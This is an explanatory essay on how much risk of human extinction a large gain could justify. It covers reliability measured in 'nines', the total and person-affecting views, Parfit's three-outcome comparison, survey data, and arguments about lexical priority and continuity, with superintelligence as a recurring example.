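# Human Extinction Against Large Gains: How Much Risk a Gamble With Humanity's Future May Carry

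## The gamble, and what "nines" measure

Some choices could greatly benefit humanity but also risk ending it. A project to cool the climate might permanently remove a danger, or might cause a catastrophe if it were done badly. Physicists who build particle colliders have had to ask whether a collision could destroy the Earth. Much of the recent literature uses the example of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, which might cure most diseases but might also kill everyone.

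Philosophers and risk analysts ask two questions about such choices. The first is whether human extinction is worse in kind than going without the benefit, so that no gain could make up for it, or is only a much larger loss. The second is how low the chance of extinction has to be before the choice becomes acceptable. The answer to the second depends on the answer to the first. If extinction is a finite loss, a big enough gain can outweigh a small enough chance of it, and we can try to calculate the highest acceptable chance. If extinction is worse in kind, the choice depends on which path has the lowest chance of extinction, and the size of the gain matters only when those chances are equal.

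### One choice, two outcomes

In the simplest case, humanity can gamble once or keep to its present course. If it gambles, everyone dies with probability p, and with probability 1 − p humanity makes a large and lasting gain, such as the end of most disease and healthy lives that last for centuries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from a choice of this form, between launching superintelligence now, at some percentage risk of immediate universal death, and never launching it. He grants that a real launch might be gradual, with no single moment of decision, but expects the problem to keep the same structure. The simple case also omits outcomes between extinction and a large gain.

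Extinction means that all human beings die and leave no human descendants. If people evolved over a million years into what biologists would call a new species, that would not count as extinction here. Existential catastrophe is a wider term that covers extinction and any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and leaves most future people with very poor lives. She also points out that humanity is bound to die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe lies in dying out early.

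The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue plan with a 90% chance of saving 100 miners and a 10% chance of saving none has an expected value of 90 lives saved, and by that measure it beats a plan that is sure to save 85. If p is the probability of extinction, the expected value of the gamble is p times the value of extinction plus (1 − p) times the value of the gain. The break-even probability is the p at which gambling and refusing have the same expected value.

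The sum depends on whose well-being counts. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, counting everyone who would ever live. A future with twenty billion good lives is then twice as good as one with ten billion of the same quality. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is judged by how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway, and adding new people does not in itself make it better. If a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, the world has missed a gain on the total view, but on the person-affecting view they have made nothing worse for the child, who never exists.

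Extinction would kill the roughly eight billion people now alive, which matters on both views. On the total view, the loss also includes everyone who might have lived later, a number that could be far larger. Greaves finds it less clear how bad extinction is on a person-affecting view. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view throughout his analysis. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that he had meant to cover the other perspective too, and that judging the best timeline all things considered would require considering factors he left out.

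### Refusing for ever, refusing for now, and asking for something safer

Anyone who refuses the gamble goes without its benefit, at least for a time. The size of this forgone gain depends on the kind of refusal. A permanent refusal gives up the whole benefit, while a delay gives up only what people would have enjoyed in the meantime, although those who die during the wait lose all of it. Holding out for a safer version means accepting whatever expense, delay or reduction in benefit the added safety requires.

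An argument that gambling today beats never gambling does not show that gambling today beats gambling in ten years, when p might be a tenth of what it is now. People who argue about such gambles often confuse the two comparisons. Bostrom moves from the first comparison to the second in his paper, after likening humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The patient can have it now, decline it, or wait in the hope that a more skilful surgeon turns up. But the disease continues while he waits, and waiting helps only if the operation becomes safer.

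Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, describes the same trade-off in terms that fit any technology. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) Transition risk is the one-off danger of making a change, and state risk is the continuing danger of living in the vulnerable condition that the change would end. Delay gives people time to find and reduce the transition risk, but it also prolongs their exposure to the state risk. In the gamble, p is the transition risk, and the state risk is the danger of staying on the present course.

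### The present course has its own risk

For natural causes, we have a good idea of how large that state risk can be. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the annual chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, the probability of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the probability would be about one in ten, so the true rate is likely below that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, gives a likely ceiling of 1 in 870,000 a year. These figures are risk bounds, which the true probability is argued not to exceed, rather than estimates of the probability itself.

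The bounds cover only hazards that earlier humans also faced, which excludes nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the field, reports two estimates of the overall risk. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, and a 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophes gave a 19% chance of extinction before 2100. These estimates agree less than they appear to, because existential catastrophes are a wider class of events than extinction. Both are subjective judgements. ÓhÉigeartaigh says it would be reasonable to see some guesswork in Ord's, and cites criticism that Ord rates the risks from climate change and engineered pandemics too high.

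Such totals can also overstate the risk of refusing a gamble, because they may include the risk of the gamble itself. More than half of Ord's one in six is the one in ten he assigns to AI that does not share human goals. If the gamble is whether to build that AI, its risk should be counted against gambling. Without it, the century's risk on the present course falls to about 7%, still far above any natural risk.

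Bostrom rejects the common comparison between launching superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because refusing to launch is not safe either. A person who declines to play roulette walks away unharmed, but the heart patient who declines surgery will die of the disease. Bostrom likewise counts ordinary deaths against refusing to launch: about 170,000 people die every day, and on the present course everyone now alive will die too. The comparison with surgery fits each living person well but fits humanity less well, because new people replace those who die, and humanity can go on for a very long time unless some catastrophe intervenes. Someone who holds the total view will give that difference great weight.

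The risk of extinction on the present course matters even to people who think extinction is worse in kind than any forgone gain. Every path carries some chance of extinction, so they cannot choose one that carries none. If they want the lowest overall chance, and success in the gamble would remove most of the other dangers, they could have reason to gamble by their own principle.

### Counting nines

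Small chances are hard to compare as percentages. Raising the chance of success from 98% to 99% halves the chance of failure, while raising it from 50% to 51% hardly changes it. Engineers who run computer services measure reliability in "nines", and the mathematician Terence Tao proposed the same unit in *Nines of safety* (2021) for the chance of avoiding death, accident or illness. A 99.9% chance of success is three nines. If the chance of failure is p, the number of nines is −log₁₀ p, so each further nine divides the chance of failure by ten.

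| Nines | Chance of success | Chance of failure | Average wait for a failure at one attempt a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 1 in 100 | 100 days |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 years |
| 4 | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 27 years |
| 5 | 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 270 years |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 1 in 1 million | 2,700 years |
| 7 | 99.99999% | 1 in 10 million | 27,000 years |
| 8 | 99.999999% | 1 in 100 million | 270,000 years |
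| 9 | 99.9999999% | 1 in 1 billion | 2.7 million years |

Tao proves in his post that if each attempt fails independently with probability p, the first failure comes on average at attempt number 1/p. The last column uses this result. At nine nines a day, the average wait is longer than the genus *Homo* has existed.

Fractions of a nine are useful too. One round of Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, has 0.8 nines of safety. Tao remarks that people happily use a weather forecast that is wrong a quarter of the time (0.6 nines), while most would refuse to board an aircraft with a 0.1% chance of crashing (three nines). Nines make risks easier to compare, but how many are enough depends on how bad failure would be.

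Nines can also be added together. A precaution that works nine times in ten adds one nine, and a seat belt, which roughly halves the chance of dying in a car accident, adds about 0.3. Reducing a 1% risk of extinction to one in a million takes four more nines. Four safeguards could provide them if each worked 90% of the time and they failed independently, but they would provide fewer if a single fault could disable all four.

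### Per use, per hour, per year, or once only

A number of nines means little without the unit it is counted over, such as an hour, a flight or a year. A machine that runs day and night with six nines of safety per hour has a nearly 1% chance of failing in a year, and is more likely than not to fail within a century. The aircraft figure of one in a billion, or nine nines, is a chance per flight hour, and becomes a different number per flight or per year. For small risks, Tao's rule of thumb is that going from a day to a year subtracts 2.6 nines, and going from a year to a century subtracts two.

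The figures for the present course also need care, because they cover different periods. A natural risk of 1 in 870,000 per year corresponds to nearly six nines, and Ord's one in six per century to 0.8. Over a century, the natural risk is about 1 in 8,700, or 3.9 nines, so the ratio between the two risks is a hundred times smaller than it first appears.

Sometimes nines measure the share of time a system is working rather than the chance of an accident. A commenter on the forum post *AI demands unprecedented reliability* gives five nines as typical for servers, which usually means about five minutes of downtime a year. This measure doesn't fit extinction, because a server can be repaired and extinction can't be reversed.

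The number of people exposed can also affect the number of nines. If a disease kills 2% of those who catch it, each patient has 1.7 nines. In a family of ten who all catch it, the chance that at least one dies is about 18% if the cases are independent, so the family as a whole has only 0.7 nines. In the simple extinction gamble, everybody lives or dies together, so each person's chance of being killed and the chance that everyone is killed are both p. A larger population therefore increases the loss without changing the number of nines.

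The gamble is "once only", so nobody can repeat it and count the extinctions. Its probability has to express how strongly the evidence supports extinction happening, as it does when a surgeon gives one patient the odds. In a discussion of *Nines of safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objects that probabilities make sense for repeated events, where one cares about the proportion of outcomes, and that existential risk is not like that. A probability for a single event can still guide a choice, but it is much harder to check than one for repeated events.

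### Taking the gamble again

Humanity may also face such a gamble more than once. If it twice accepts a 1% risk of extinction for a great gain, its chance of surviving both gambles is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. For n gambles that each carry a risk p, the chance is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, the chance of survival falls to one half after 69 gambles and to about 10% after 230. Someone who judges each offer separately will see a 1% risk every time and miss how the risk accumulates.

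The limit on one gamble therefore depends on how many others will follow. To keep the total risk over ten gambles to 1%, each may carry a risk of only about 0.1%, which is three nines instead of two. Over a hundred gambles, each may carry only about 0.01%, or four nines. The rule that ten repetitions remove one nine works as long as the total risk stays small.

All this arithmetic assumes that the gambles are independent, and Tao warns that repetition may lower reliability much less when they are not. In his example, some workers never fail at a task and the rest always do. If 99 in 100 are reliable, a worker picked at random has two nines of reliability on the first attempt and still has two nines over 69 attempts, because chance affects only the choice of worker. Some gambles with extinction may be like this. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports estimates of the chance of catastrophe at the RHIC particle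 collider that range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million, or between five and 7.7 nines. A catastrophe was possible only under alternatives to the favoured theories of physics. Which theory is true does not change between runs of the machine, so most of the risk would lie in the early runs. This reasoning does not apply to a series of gambles that each involve a new and different technology.

The present course is also a repeated gamble, since humanity has to survive it every year. Binder uses an extinction rate of 0.1% a year as an illustration. If that rate never changed, humanity would have an even chance of lasting 693 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. He concludes that if the annual risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, humanity should sooner or later take a gamble that would end that risk, however dangerous the gamble, because otherwise extinction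 is eventually certain. That condition matters a great deal, because if the annual risk started at 0.1% and halved every century, humanity would have about an 82% chance of never going extinct from it.

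## How bad human extinction would be

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is the best of the three and extinction the worst. Parfit thought the difference between the 99% war and extinction was far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most people to believe the opposite.

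### Why killing the last 1% might be the greater loss

With eight billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would kill another 80 million. If only deaths count, the difference between peace and the war is 99 times the difference between the war and extinction. After the war, the 80 million survivors could rebuild, and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years, whereas civilisation so far has lasted only a few thousand. Extinction would prevent this future, and that loss mattered most to Parfit, as Schubert (2018) explained in a talk on the comparison.

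Killing the last 1% of humanity can be worse than killing the other 99% even if humanity's future would not have been very long. Suppose humanity would otherwise keep a steady population of eight billion, with lives of 80 years, which means 100 million births a year. If a life that never begins counts as much as a death, 79 years of lost births are enough to make killing the last 1% worse. Bostrom has called 10¹⁶ future lives a conservative estimate of humanity's potential. On that figure, killing the last 1% is more than a million times worse than killing the other 99%.

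The ratio depends heavily on how long humanity would last. At a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the expected future is about a thousand years, or 100 billion births. The step from the 99% war to extinction is then only about 13 times as large as the step from peace to that war, ignoring births lost while the survivors rebuild. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, discusses the objection that extinction at any particular moment is a very small loss, because if humanity had narrowly escaped, the same cause would probably have finished it off soon afterwards. He compares this with a young woman who is killed when she steps in front of a bus. If we imagine that she instead survives the crash with terrible injuries and dies a few weeks later, the bus seems to have deprived her of only those weeks, which can't be right. A deliberate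 gamble avoids most of this puzzle, because we know the alternative is the future humanity would have had by refusing, with all the dangers of the present course.

Someone who rejects Parfit's ranking and counts only deaths has to accept that extinction is only about 1% worse than a war that kills 99% of people. If they could reduce either the chance of the war by 1.02 percentage points or the chance of extinction by one point, they should reduce the chance of the war. They would also think the gamble could lose at most eight billion lives, which is much easier to weigh against a large benefit to eight billion people than a loss of 10¹⁶ lives would be.

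### How people answer Parfit's question

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about other people's views. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They avoided the word "peace" because of its pleasant associations, and chose 80% rather than 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked extinction worst and no catastrophe best then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying.

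The researchers also varied the wording at random. Some participants read about zebras instead of humans, and others about a catastrophe that left people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third group read the original outcomes with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. A fourth read that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share of each group who judged the step to extinction to be the greater one.

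| Wording | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Excellent future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

As Parfit guessed, most members of the public, when given no prompt, found the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead greater than the step from 80% dead to extinction. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term, because the answers shift when the victims are zebras or when the question mentions the future. The result for sterility is weaker than the others. It was clear in the British sample of 1,251, but in the American sample of 855 the difference from the unprompted group fell just short of statistical significance.

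The prompts do not show that people would agree with Parfit if they thought harder, since half of the British participants who read the reminder still disagreed with him. The wording with the excellent future removes a sceptic's doubt about whether the future would be good. The choice of 80% matters too. Going from peace to 80% dead involves four times as many deaths as going from 80% dead to extinction, whereas with Parfit's 99% the first step involves 99 times as many as the second. His original numbers might have won him even less support. The researchers recruited the 65 people in the last column partly through the Effective Altruism newsletter, and many had probably met Parfit's argument already.

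The team itself ran the repeats with the American and Oxford samples. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked whether extinction within a century would be good, bad or neither, instead of repeating the three-outcome question. Between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample called it bad, compared with 78% of Americans in the earlier study. Between 21% and 27% said neither. The strongest reasons participants gave for calling it bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of the dying.

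Coleman and colleagues also found that people's priorities change little with the scale of the loss. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction should be society's highest priority. In another experiment, some participants first considered a risk to a city of one million people. This lowered the median chance of extinction they required to make prevention the highest priority from 20% to 9.5%, but made them no more willing to put preventing extinction ahead of healthcare or education when they had to choose.

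### The people alive when it happens

Philosophers who agree that extinction would be terrible disagree about why. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes "equivalence views", on which extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about, from "further-loss views", on which the absence of humanity afterwards is also bad. On an equivalence view, a sudden extinction today would be as bad as eight billion early deaths and the suffering they involved.

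The obvious difficulty for an equivalence view is an extinction that kills nobody. If everyone became sterile tomorrow but lived out a normal lifespan, there would seem to be little to regret on this view, yet most people would be horrified. Defenders can reply that much of this horror is on behalf of the living, because people who wanted children would have none and the last generation would grow old with nobody to look after it.

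Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar position from contractualism, the moral theory of T. M. Scanlon. Contractualism holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject, on personal grounds, any principle that permitted it. Finneron-Burns considers four possible reasons against extinction: it would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two. People who never exist cannot reject a principle, and the end of civilisation is not in itself a personal complaint. On this view, an extinction that everyone freely chose and that hurt nobody would not be wrong.

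Her account does not yield a total that could go into an expected-value calculation, because contractualists compare individuals' complaints one at a time instead of adding them together. Eight billion deaths therefore do not combine into one enormous complaint. The case against the gamble depends on each person's risk of being killed and how strongly each could object to that risk.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) dispute Finneron-Burns's assumption that people can have no claim to be brought into existence. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, they argue that even a unanimous and painless extinction would wrong somebody, because earlier generations gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity and extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. Finneron-Burns replied in 2022 that this argument relies on an unsupported assumption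 about the benefit of being brought into existence. Even if the argument succeeds, the wrong done to past generations hardly seems comparable to eight billion deaths.

### Lives that depend on successors

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives living people another reason to care about extinction. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live to old age but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He thinks many people would lose interest in much of what they do, even though the disaster would not shorten their lives. An essay in the New Statesman (2020) gives examples of what they might give up. Medical researchers and political activists often work for goals they don't expect to see reached, and people who devote themselves to philosophy, literature, sport or religion take part in something that began before them and that they expect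 to continue.

The loss Scheffler describes falls on people who are alive, so it is limited by how much value their lives can lose. It would be greatest in a slow extinction that everyone could see coming. If the gamble killed everyone instantly, no one would have time to despair, though a researcher's work on a cure would still have come to nothing.

One objection is that everyone already knows humanity will end, since the Earth will not stay habitable for ever, and hardly anyone thinks this is a reason to stop looking for a cure for cancer. The natural reply is that timing matters. A cure found next century would help a vast number of people before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, but nobody if humanity dies out next year. This reply limits what the argument can prove, because it gives people a reason to want many more generations but not obviously a reason to prefer a million more years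 to a hundred thousand.

Handfield thinks the main reasons for prolonging the species are of this sort, and come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He argues that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending it. A future generation may then face a tragic conflict between its attachments and an impartial duty to die out.

### The people who would never live

The total view implies the largest loss from extinction, because it counts the well-being of everyone who would have lived. On this view, extinction is a million times worse than a war that kills 99% of people.

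People who hold the person-affecting view reject the premise because they see reason to make people happy but none to create additional happy people. Ordinary opinion seems divided on this. Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from one to seven, close to the midpoint.

Supporters of the total view reply that their opponents have trouble staying neutral about creating people. Almost everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create a child whose whole life would be agony. But if future misery counts against creating people and future happiness doesn't count in favour, any future with some miserable lives is bad on balance, and extinction starts to look like an improvement. The philosopher John Broome raises another problem, which he calls greediness. A policy might slightly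 harm everyone now alive and also cause a billion extra happy people to exist. The harm ought to make the outcome worse. But if an outcome with added people is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the one without them, the extra billion can cancel the harm. The outcome then no longer counts as worse, even though adding people was supposed to be neutral.

Another objection does not depend on neutrality. In an article that Queen's University announced, the philosopher Owen Clifton points out that a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia if enough people lived in it. On the total view, losing that dystopia would be worse than losing the utopia. Supporters can accept this and reply that our intuitions are unreliable about huge numbers. But the example shows that the loss, on their view, comes largely from the size of the population and may have little to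 do with anything we would recognise as a good future.

### Humanity as something worth preserving

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, explains why extinction would be bad without appealing to a duty to create happy people. He holds that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art or a natural wonder is, and that the right response to something with final value is to want it to survive. G. A. Cohen's conservatism supports a similar conclusion, since he thought we have reason to keep valuable things we already have, even when we could replace them with something slightly better. Mogensen groups Cohen with Frick among those who want to conserve humanity as an existing thing of value.

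This account supports Parfit's ranking in a different way. Humanity would survive the 99% war, though terribly reduced, so its final value would be lost only when the last 1% died. The loss does not grow in proportion to the number of future people, because a population of twenty billion is not twice as much humanity as a population of ten billion. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen, 2023) develops an idea first proposed by Jonathan Bennett, that extinction soon would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business undone. This idea does not depend on counting lives either. Neither idea puts a number on the loss that we could compare with the value of a cure for disease.

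Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that this missing number is a serious problem. He calls the positions of Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard "additional value views", because they count something in addition to the well-being of future people. He first imagines a future in which everyone, forever, has a life just barely not worth living. Extinction would surely be better, even if humanity has some value of its own. He then imagines a future in which every life is just barely worth living, which most people would prefer to extinction.

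Fanciullo places a long series of futures between these two, each with one more good life and one fewer bad life than the one before. Somewhere in the series, continued existence becomes better than extinction. If only well-being counts, that happens exactly where the good begins to outweigh the bad. If humanity has value of its own, it should happen earlier, while the balance of well-being is still negative. If extinction is better as soon as the balance drops below zero by a single life, the special value of humanity is no greater than the difference between a life barely worth living and one barely not worth living, which is much less than Frick had in mind. If the change comes at a more negative balance, Fanciullo sees no principled reason to put it at one place instead of another.

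A defender might answer that some of these futures and extinction are only "imprecisely equal", to use Parfit's phrase. In his example, neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but they were not exactly equal either, because one more scientific paper would not have made Einstein the greater genius. Fanciullo replies that there must still be a point in the series where imprecise equality ends and extinction becomes better, and that this point looks just as arbitrary.

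Fanciullo's argument is less damaging than it first appears. He grants that the boundary may exist even if nobody can find it, and that he has not shown additional value views to be false. Any view that recognises two different kinds of value has the same problem. Few people could say exactly how much pain it would be worth inflicting to save the *Mona Lisa*, but it doesn't follow that the painting has no value beyond the pleasure it gives. The sharp line in Fanciullo's preferred view requires a precise zero on the scale of well-being, which nobody knows how to locate either. He does establish that the value of humanity itself can make extinction worse but that nobody has yet said how large that value is, which matters for anyone trying to set a limit on the gamble.

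### Whether the future would be good

The argument so far assumes that the future will be worth having. Parfit returned to this assumption in *On What Matters* (2011), the last book he published in his lifetime. As Mogensen recounts, Parfit asked whether the good in human history, past and future, would outweigh the suffering. He leaned towards yes, writing that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good", but Mogensen notes that "might" is much weaker than "will".

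Others are more pessimistic. David Benatar holds that every human life contains too much suffering to be worth starting, and that it would be better if there were no more people. Paul Taylor wrote that the rest of the living world would probably greet our extinction with a hearty "Good riddance!", and Todd May argues that the torment we inflict on animals is a reason to consider seriously whether our extinction would be desirable. But human extinction would not end all animal suffering. A bioengineered pandemic that killed every human would be unlikely to wipe out distantly related species, as Mogensen points out, so wild animals would go on suffering with nobody left who might help them.

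Suffering-focused views prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. On the strictest of them, negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts, so a painless extinction would be a gain because it would prevent all future human suffering. The standard objection, which R. N. Smart raised in 1958, is that a ruler who could kill everyone instantly and painlessly would then have a duty to do so. Many people with suffering-focused views avoid this conclusion by giving suffering extra weight while still valuing other things, or by accepting a separate prohibition on killing.

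Moderate doubt about whether the future will be good still leaves the expected loss from extinction very large. If the future has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being equally bad, its expected value is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, times that of a certainly good future. A fifth of 10¹⁶ lives is 2 × 10¹⁵. At a 50% chance of a good future, the expected value is zero, and below 50% survival is worse than extinction in expectation, leaving aside the harm to people now alive. On the total view, a small change in this probability near 50% can therefore change whether extinction counts as a loss.

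### Whether successors could take humanity's place

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AI systems that replaced humanity could carry on much of what matters. If he is right, the future could still be valuable even if every human died. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, observes that whether we ought to prevent extinction often depends on what we mean by humanity, which depends on what we value about humans. Mogensen imagines billions of minds running on computers, copied long ago from human brains, with characters much like ours. Many people would not call that extinction. Barnett's claim goes further because it includes minds that were never human.

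How much successors could make up for human extinction depends on why extinction would be bad. They would not compensate the eight billion people who died to make way for them, so they do not weaken the contractualist's complaint. If humanity is something to preserve, as Frick and Cohen believe, replacing it would not make up for its loss, just as a fine new painting does not make up for burning an old one. Scheffler's researchers and activists might be partly consoled if the successors continued their work. The total view favours Barnett most, since on that view happy lives are equally good whoever lives them, and successors who were numerous and happy enough could make up for the whole loss.

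Even then, the successors would need to be conscious, or at least capable of faring well or badly, and their lives would need to go well. Mogensen warns that digital minds may be so unlike any we know that they are very hard to reason about in advance. They could be easy to copy in huge numbers, and their lives could be far better or far worse than any animal's. Anyone who relies on them to make extinction less bad is therefore also gambling that their lives will go well.

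## Whether any gain could justify a risk of extinction

Someone who calls extinction "categorically worse" than a forgone gain could mean three things. The first is strict priority, the claim that no gain, however large, makes up for any increase in the chance of extinction. Only this claim would settle the gamble without weighing the gain against the risk. The second, weaker claim is that extinction is so bad that only an enormous gain could justify even a small chance of it. The third is that extinction is permanent, whereas people who refuse a gain today can usually take it later.

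### Strict priority when every path is risky

Philosophers also call strict priority "lexical", because a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) collects examples, including Cardinal Newman's view that a single venial sin is worse than any amount of worldly suffering, and the view of some believers in the sanctity of life that death has infinite weight. Giving every death infinite weight would not rule out the gamble, because people also die every day on the present course and those deaths would have infinite weight too, so the priority has to attach to the end of humanity itself.

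Giving survival strict priority over gains would be easy if outcomes were certain, but every option carries some chance of extinction. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, explain how strict priority works under uncertainty. Suppose an outcome scores 1 if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't. The expected score of a risky option is then its chance of survival. If that score has priority, we must choose the option with the higher chance, however small the difference and whatever else the options offer. Strict priority therefore means minimising the total chance of extinction, with gains counting only to break exact ties, which hardly ever happen.

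Strict priority for avoiding extinction would forbid a treatment that ended all disease but raised the chance of extinction by one in 10²⁰. Even if extinction meant the loss of 10¹⁶ future lives, the expected loss from the treatment would be a ten-thousandth of one life. The same rule can also require a gamble. Suppose the present course carries a 7% risk of extinction over the century, and a project with a 2% risk of its own would cut the remaining risk to 3%. The project would lower the total to about 4.9%, so the rule would require it even if success left everyone poor for ever.

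*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, has an example in which lowering the risk is a mistake even for someone who cares mainly about the far future. Small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable, permanently. If the future is worth 100 without such a government, refusing to form one has an expected value of 99, and forming one has a value of 95. The paper splits the change into two parts:

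- the change in the chance of survival, multiplied by the value the future would otherwise have: 0.01 × 100 = +1
- the new chance of survival, multiplied by the change in the future's value: 1 × (−5) = −5

The total is −4. Strict priority counts only the first part and favours the government. If the terrorists had posed a risk above 5%, the ordinary calculation would also have favoured the government, so the example is compatible with thinking extinction extremely bad.

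The paper uses this case against Bostrom's principle "Maxipok", which tells altruists to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Bostrom proposed it as a rule of thumb, so it doesn't depend on extinction being worse in kind. If almost all possible futures are either very good or nearly worthless, reducing the chance of a worthless one is nearly the same as increasing expected value. *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes that premise because a permanent dictator, for instance, could make the world almost anything between terrible and excellent.

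### Setting a level below which gains count

One way Huemer considers to soften a strict priority is to apply it only when the bad result is certain. But the gamble carries only a risk of extinction, so the priority would never apply to it.

The other is a threshold probability, above which no gain is enough and below which gains count in the ordinary way. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and two projects each carry a risk of 0.7 in a million. Each is permissible if the gain is big enough, but together they carry a risk of about 1.4 in a million, which no gain can justify. Huemer objects that two acts, each permissible whether or not the other is done, should not become wrong as a pair. Applying the limit to all projects together, as a budget, removes the contradiction, but then whether one project is acceptable depends on what everyone else has done, is doing and will do.

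A defender could also treat chances below some tiny level as zero. This would allow the treatment that ends all disease, but only by letting a gain outweigh an added chance of extinction, which strict priority was supposed to rule out. The ignored chances also add up. A billion independent projects, each with a one-in-a-billion risk, would together have about a 63% chance of causing extinction.

Huemer also discusses an absolute form of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that intentionally harming innocent people is always wrong, but harming them as a foreseen side effect is sometimes permissible. People can control their intentions much more than distant consequences, so an absolute ban on intentional harm is less demanding than a ban on every risk. But it does not rule out the gamble, because those who take it are trying to cure disease and would cause extinction only by accident.

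Some philosophers think strict priorities can survive these problems. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends them as a satisfactory guide to risky choices. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* offers a decision-theoretic version of the precautionary principle for severe environmental harms, which the philosopher Steel had apparently thought impossible. Such work can answer the charge that strict priority is incoherent. But a coherent rule can still be too demanding, and it is plainly too demanding to give up a cure for all disease to avoid a one in 10²⁰ risk of extinction.

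### Reaching disaster by small steps

According to the continuity argument, strict priority conflicts with judgements almost everyone accepts. Decision theorists usually assume continuity: if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Strict priority violates this assumption when the worst outcome is extinction.

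Larry Temkin's example, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz examine, makes the denial look sensible. For someone who earns over a million dollars a year, it may seem that no chance of earning one dollar more is worth any risk, however small, of earning nothing. But the incomes from that one down to zero form a sequence, each a dollar lower than the last. Between any two neighbouring incomes, a good enough chance of gaining a dollar seems to make up for some risk of losing one.

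Temkin's own proof failed because it assumed expected-value reasoning, which already includes continuity. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give a better one. Take five outcomes from A, the best, to E, the worst, and suppose that:

1. B is exactly as good as some gamble between A and C.
2. C is exactly as good as some gamble between B and D.
3. D is exactly as good as some gamble between C and E.

If we replace D in the second gamble with the gamble that is as good as D, and then replace C in the first gamble with the result, we find that B is exactly as good as a compound gamble that can end in E and can never do better than A. If every gamble is an even chance, the compound gamble gives A with probability 1/2, B with 1/4, and C and E with 1/8 each. In general, if p, p′ and p″ are the chances of the better result at each step, the chance of E is (1 − p)(1 − p′)(1 − p″), which is never zero.

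A sequence of outcomes can also run from the present world plus a cure for some mild disease, to the present world without the cure, and then through one added death at a time until nobody is left. If a trade is possible at every step, a chance of the cure is worth some risk of extinction. However, the proof gives no useful limit on that risk. With even chances at every step, the limit would be one half multiplied by itself about eight billion times.

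One could resist the argument by saying that the row contains an infinite drop in value, most naturally at the point where the survivors become too few to rebuild. But each extra death probably makes recovery only a little less likely, so the loss of humanity's future is spread over many steps, each of which slightly increases the chance of extinction. Calling one of those increases infinitely bad assumes strict priority instead of defending it.

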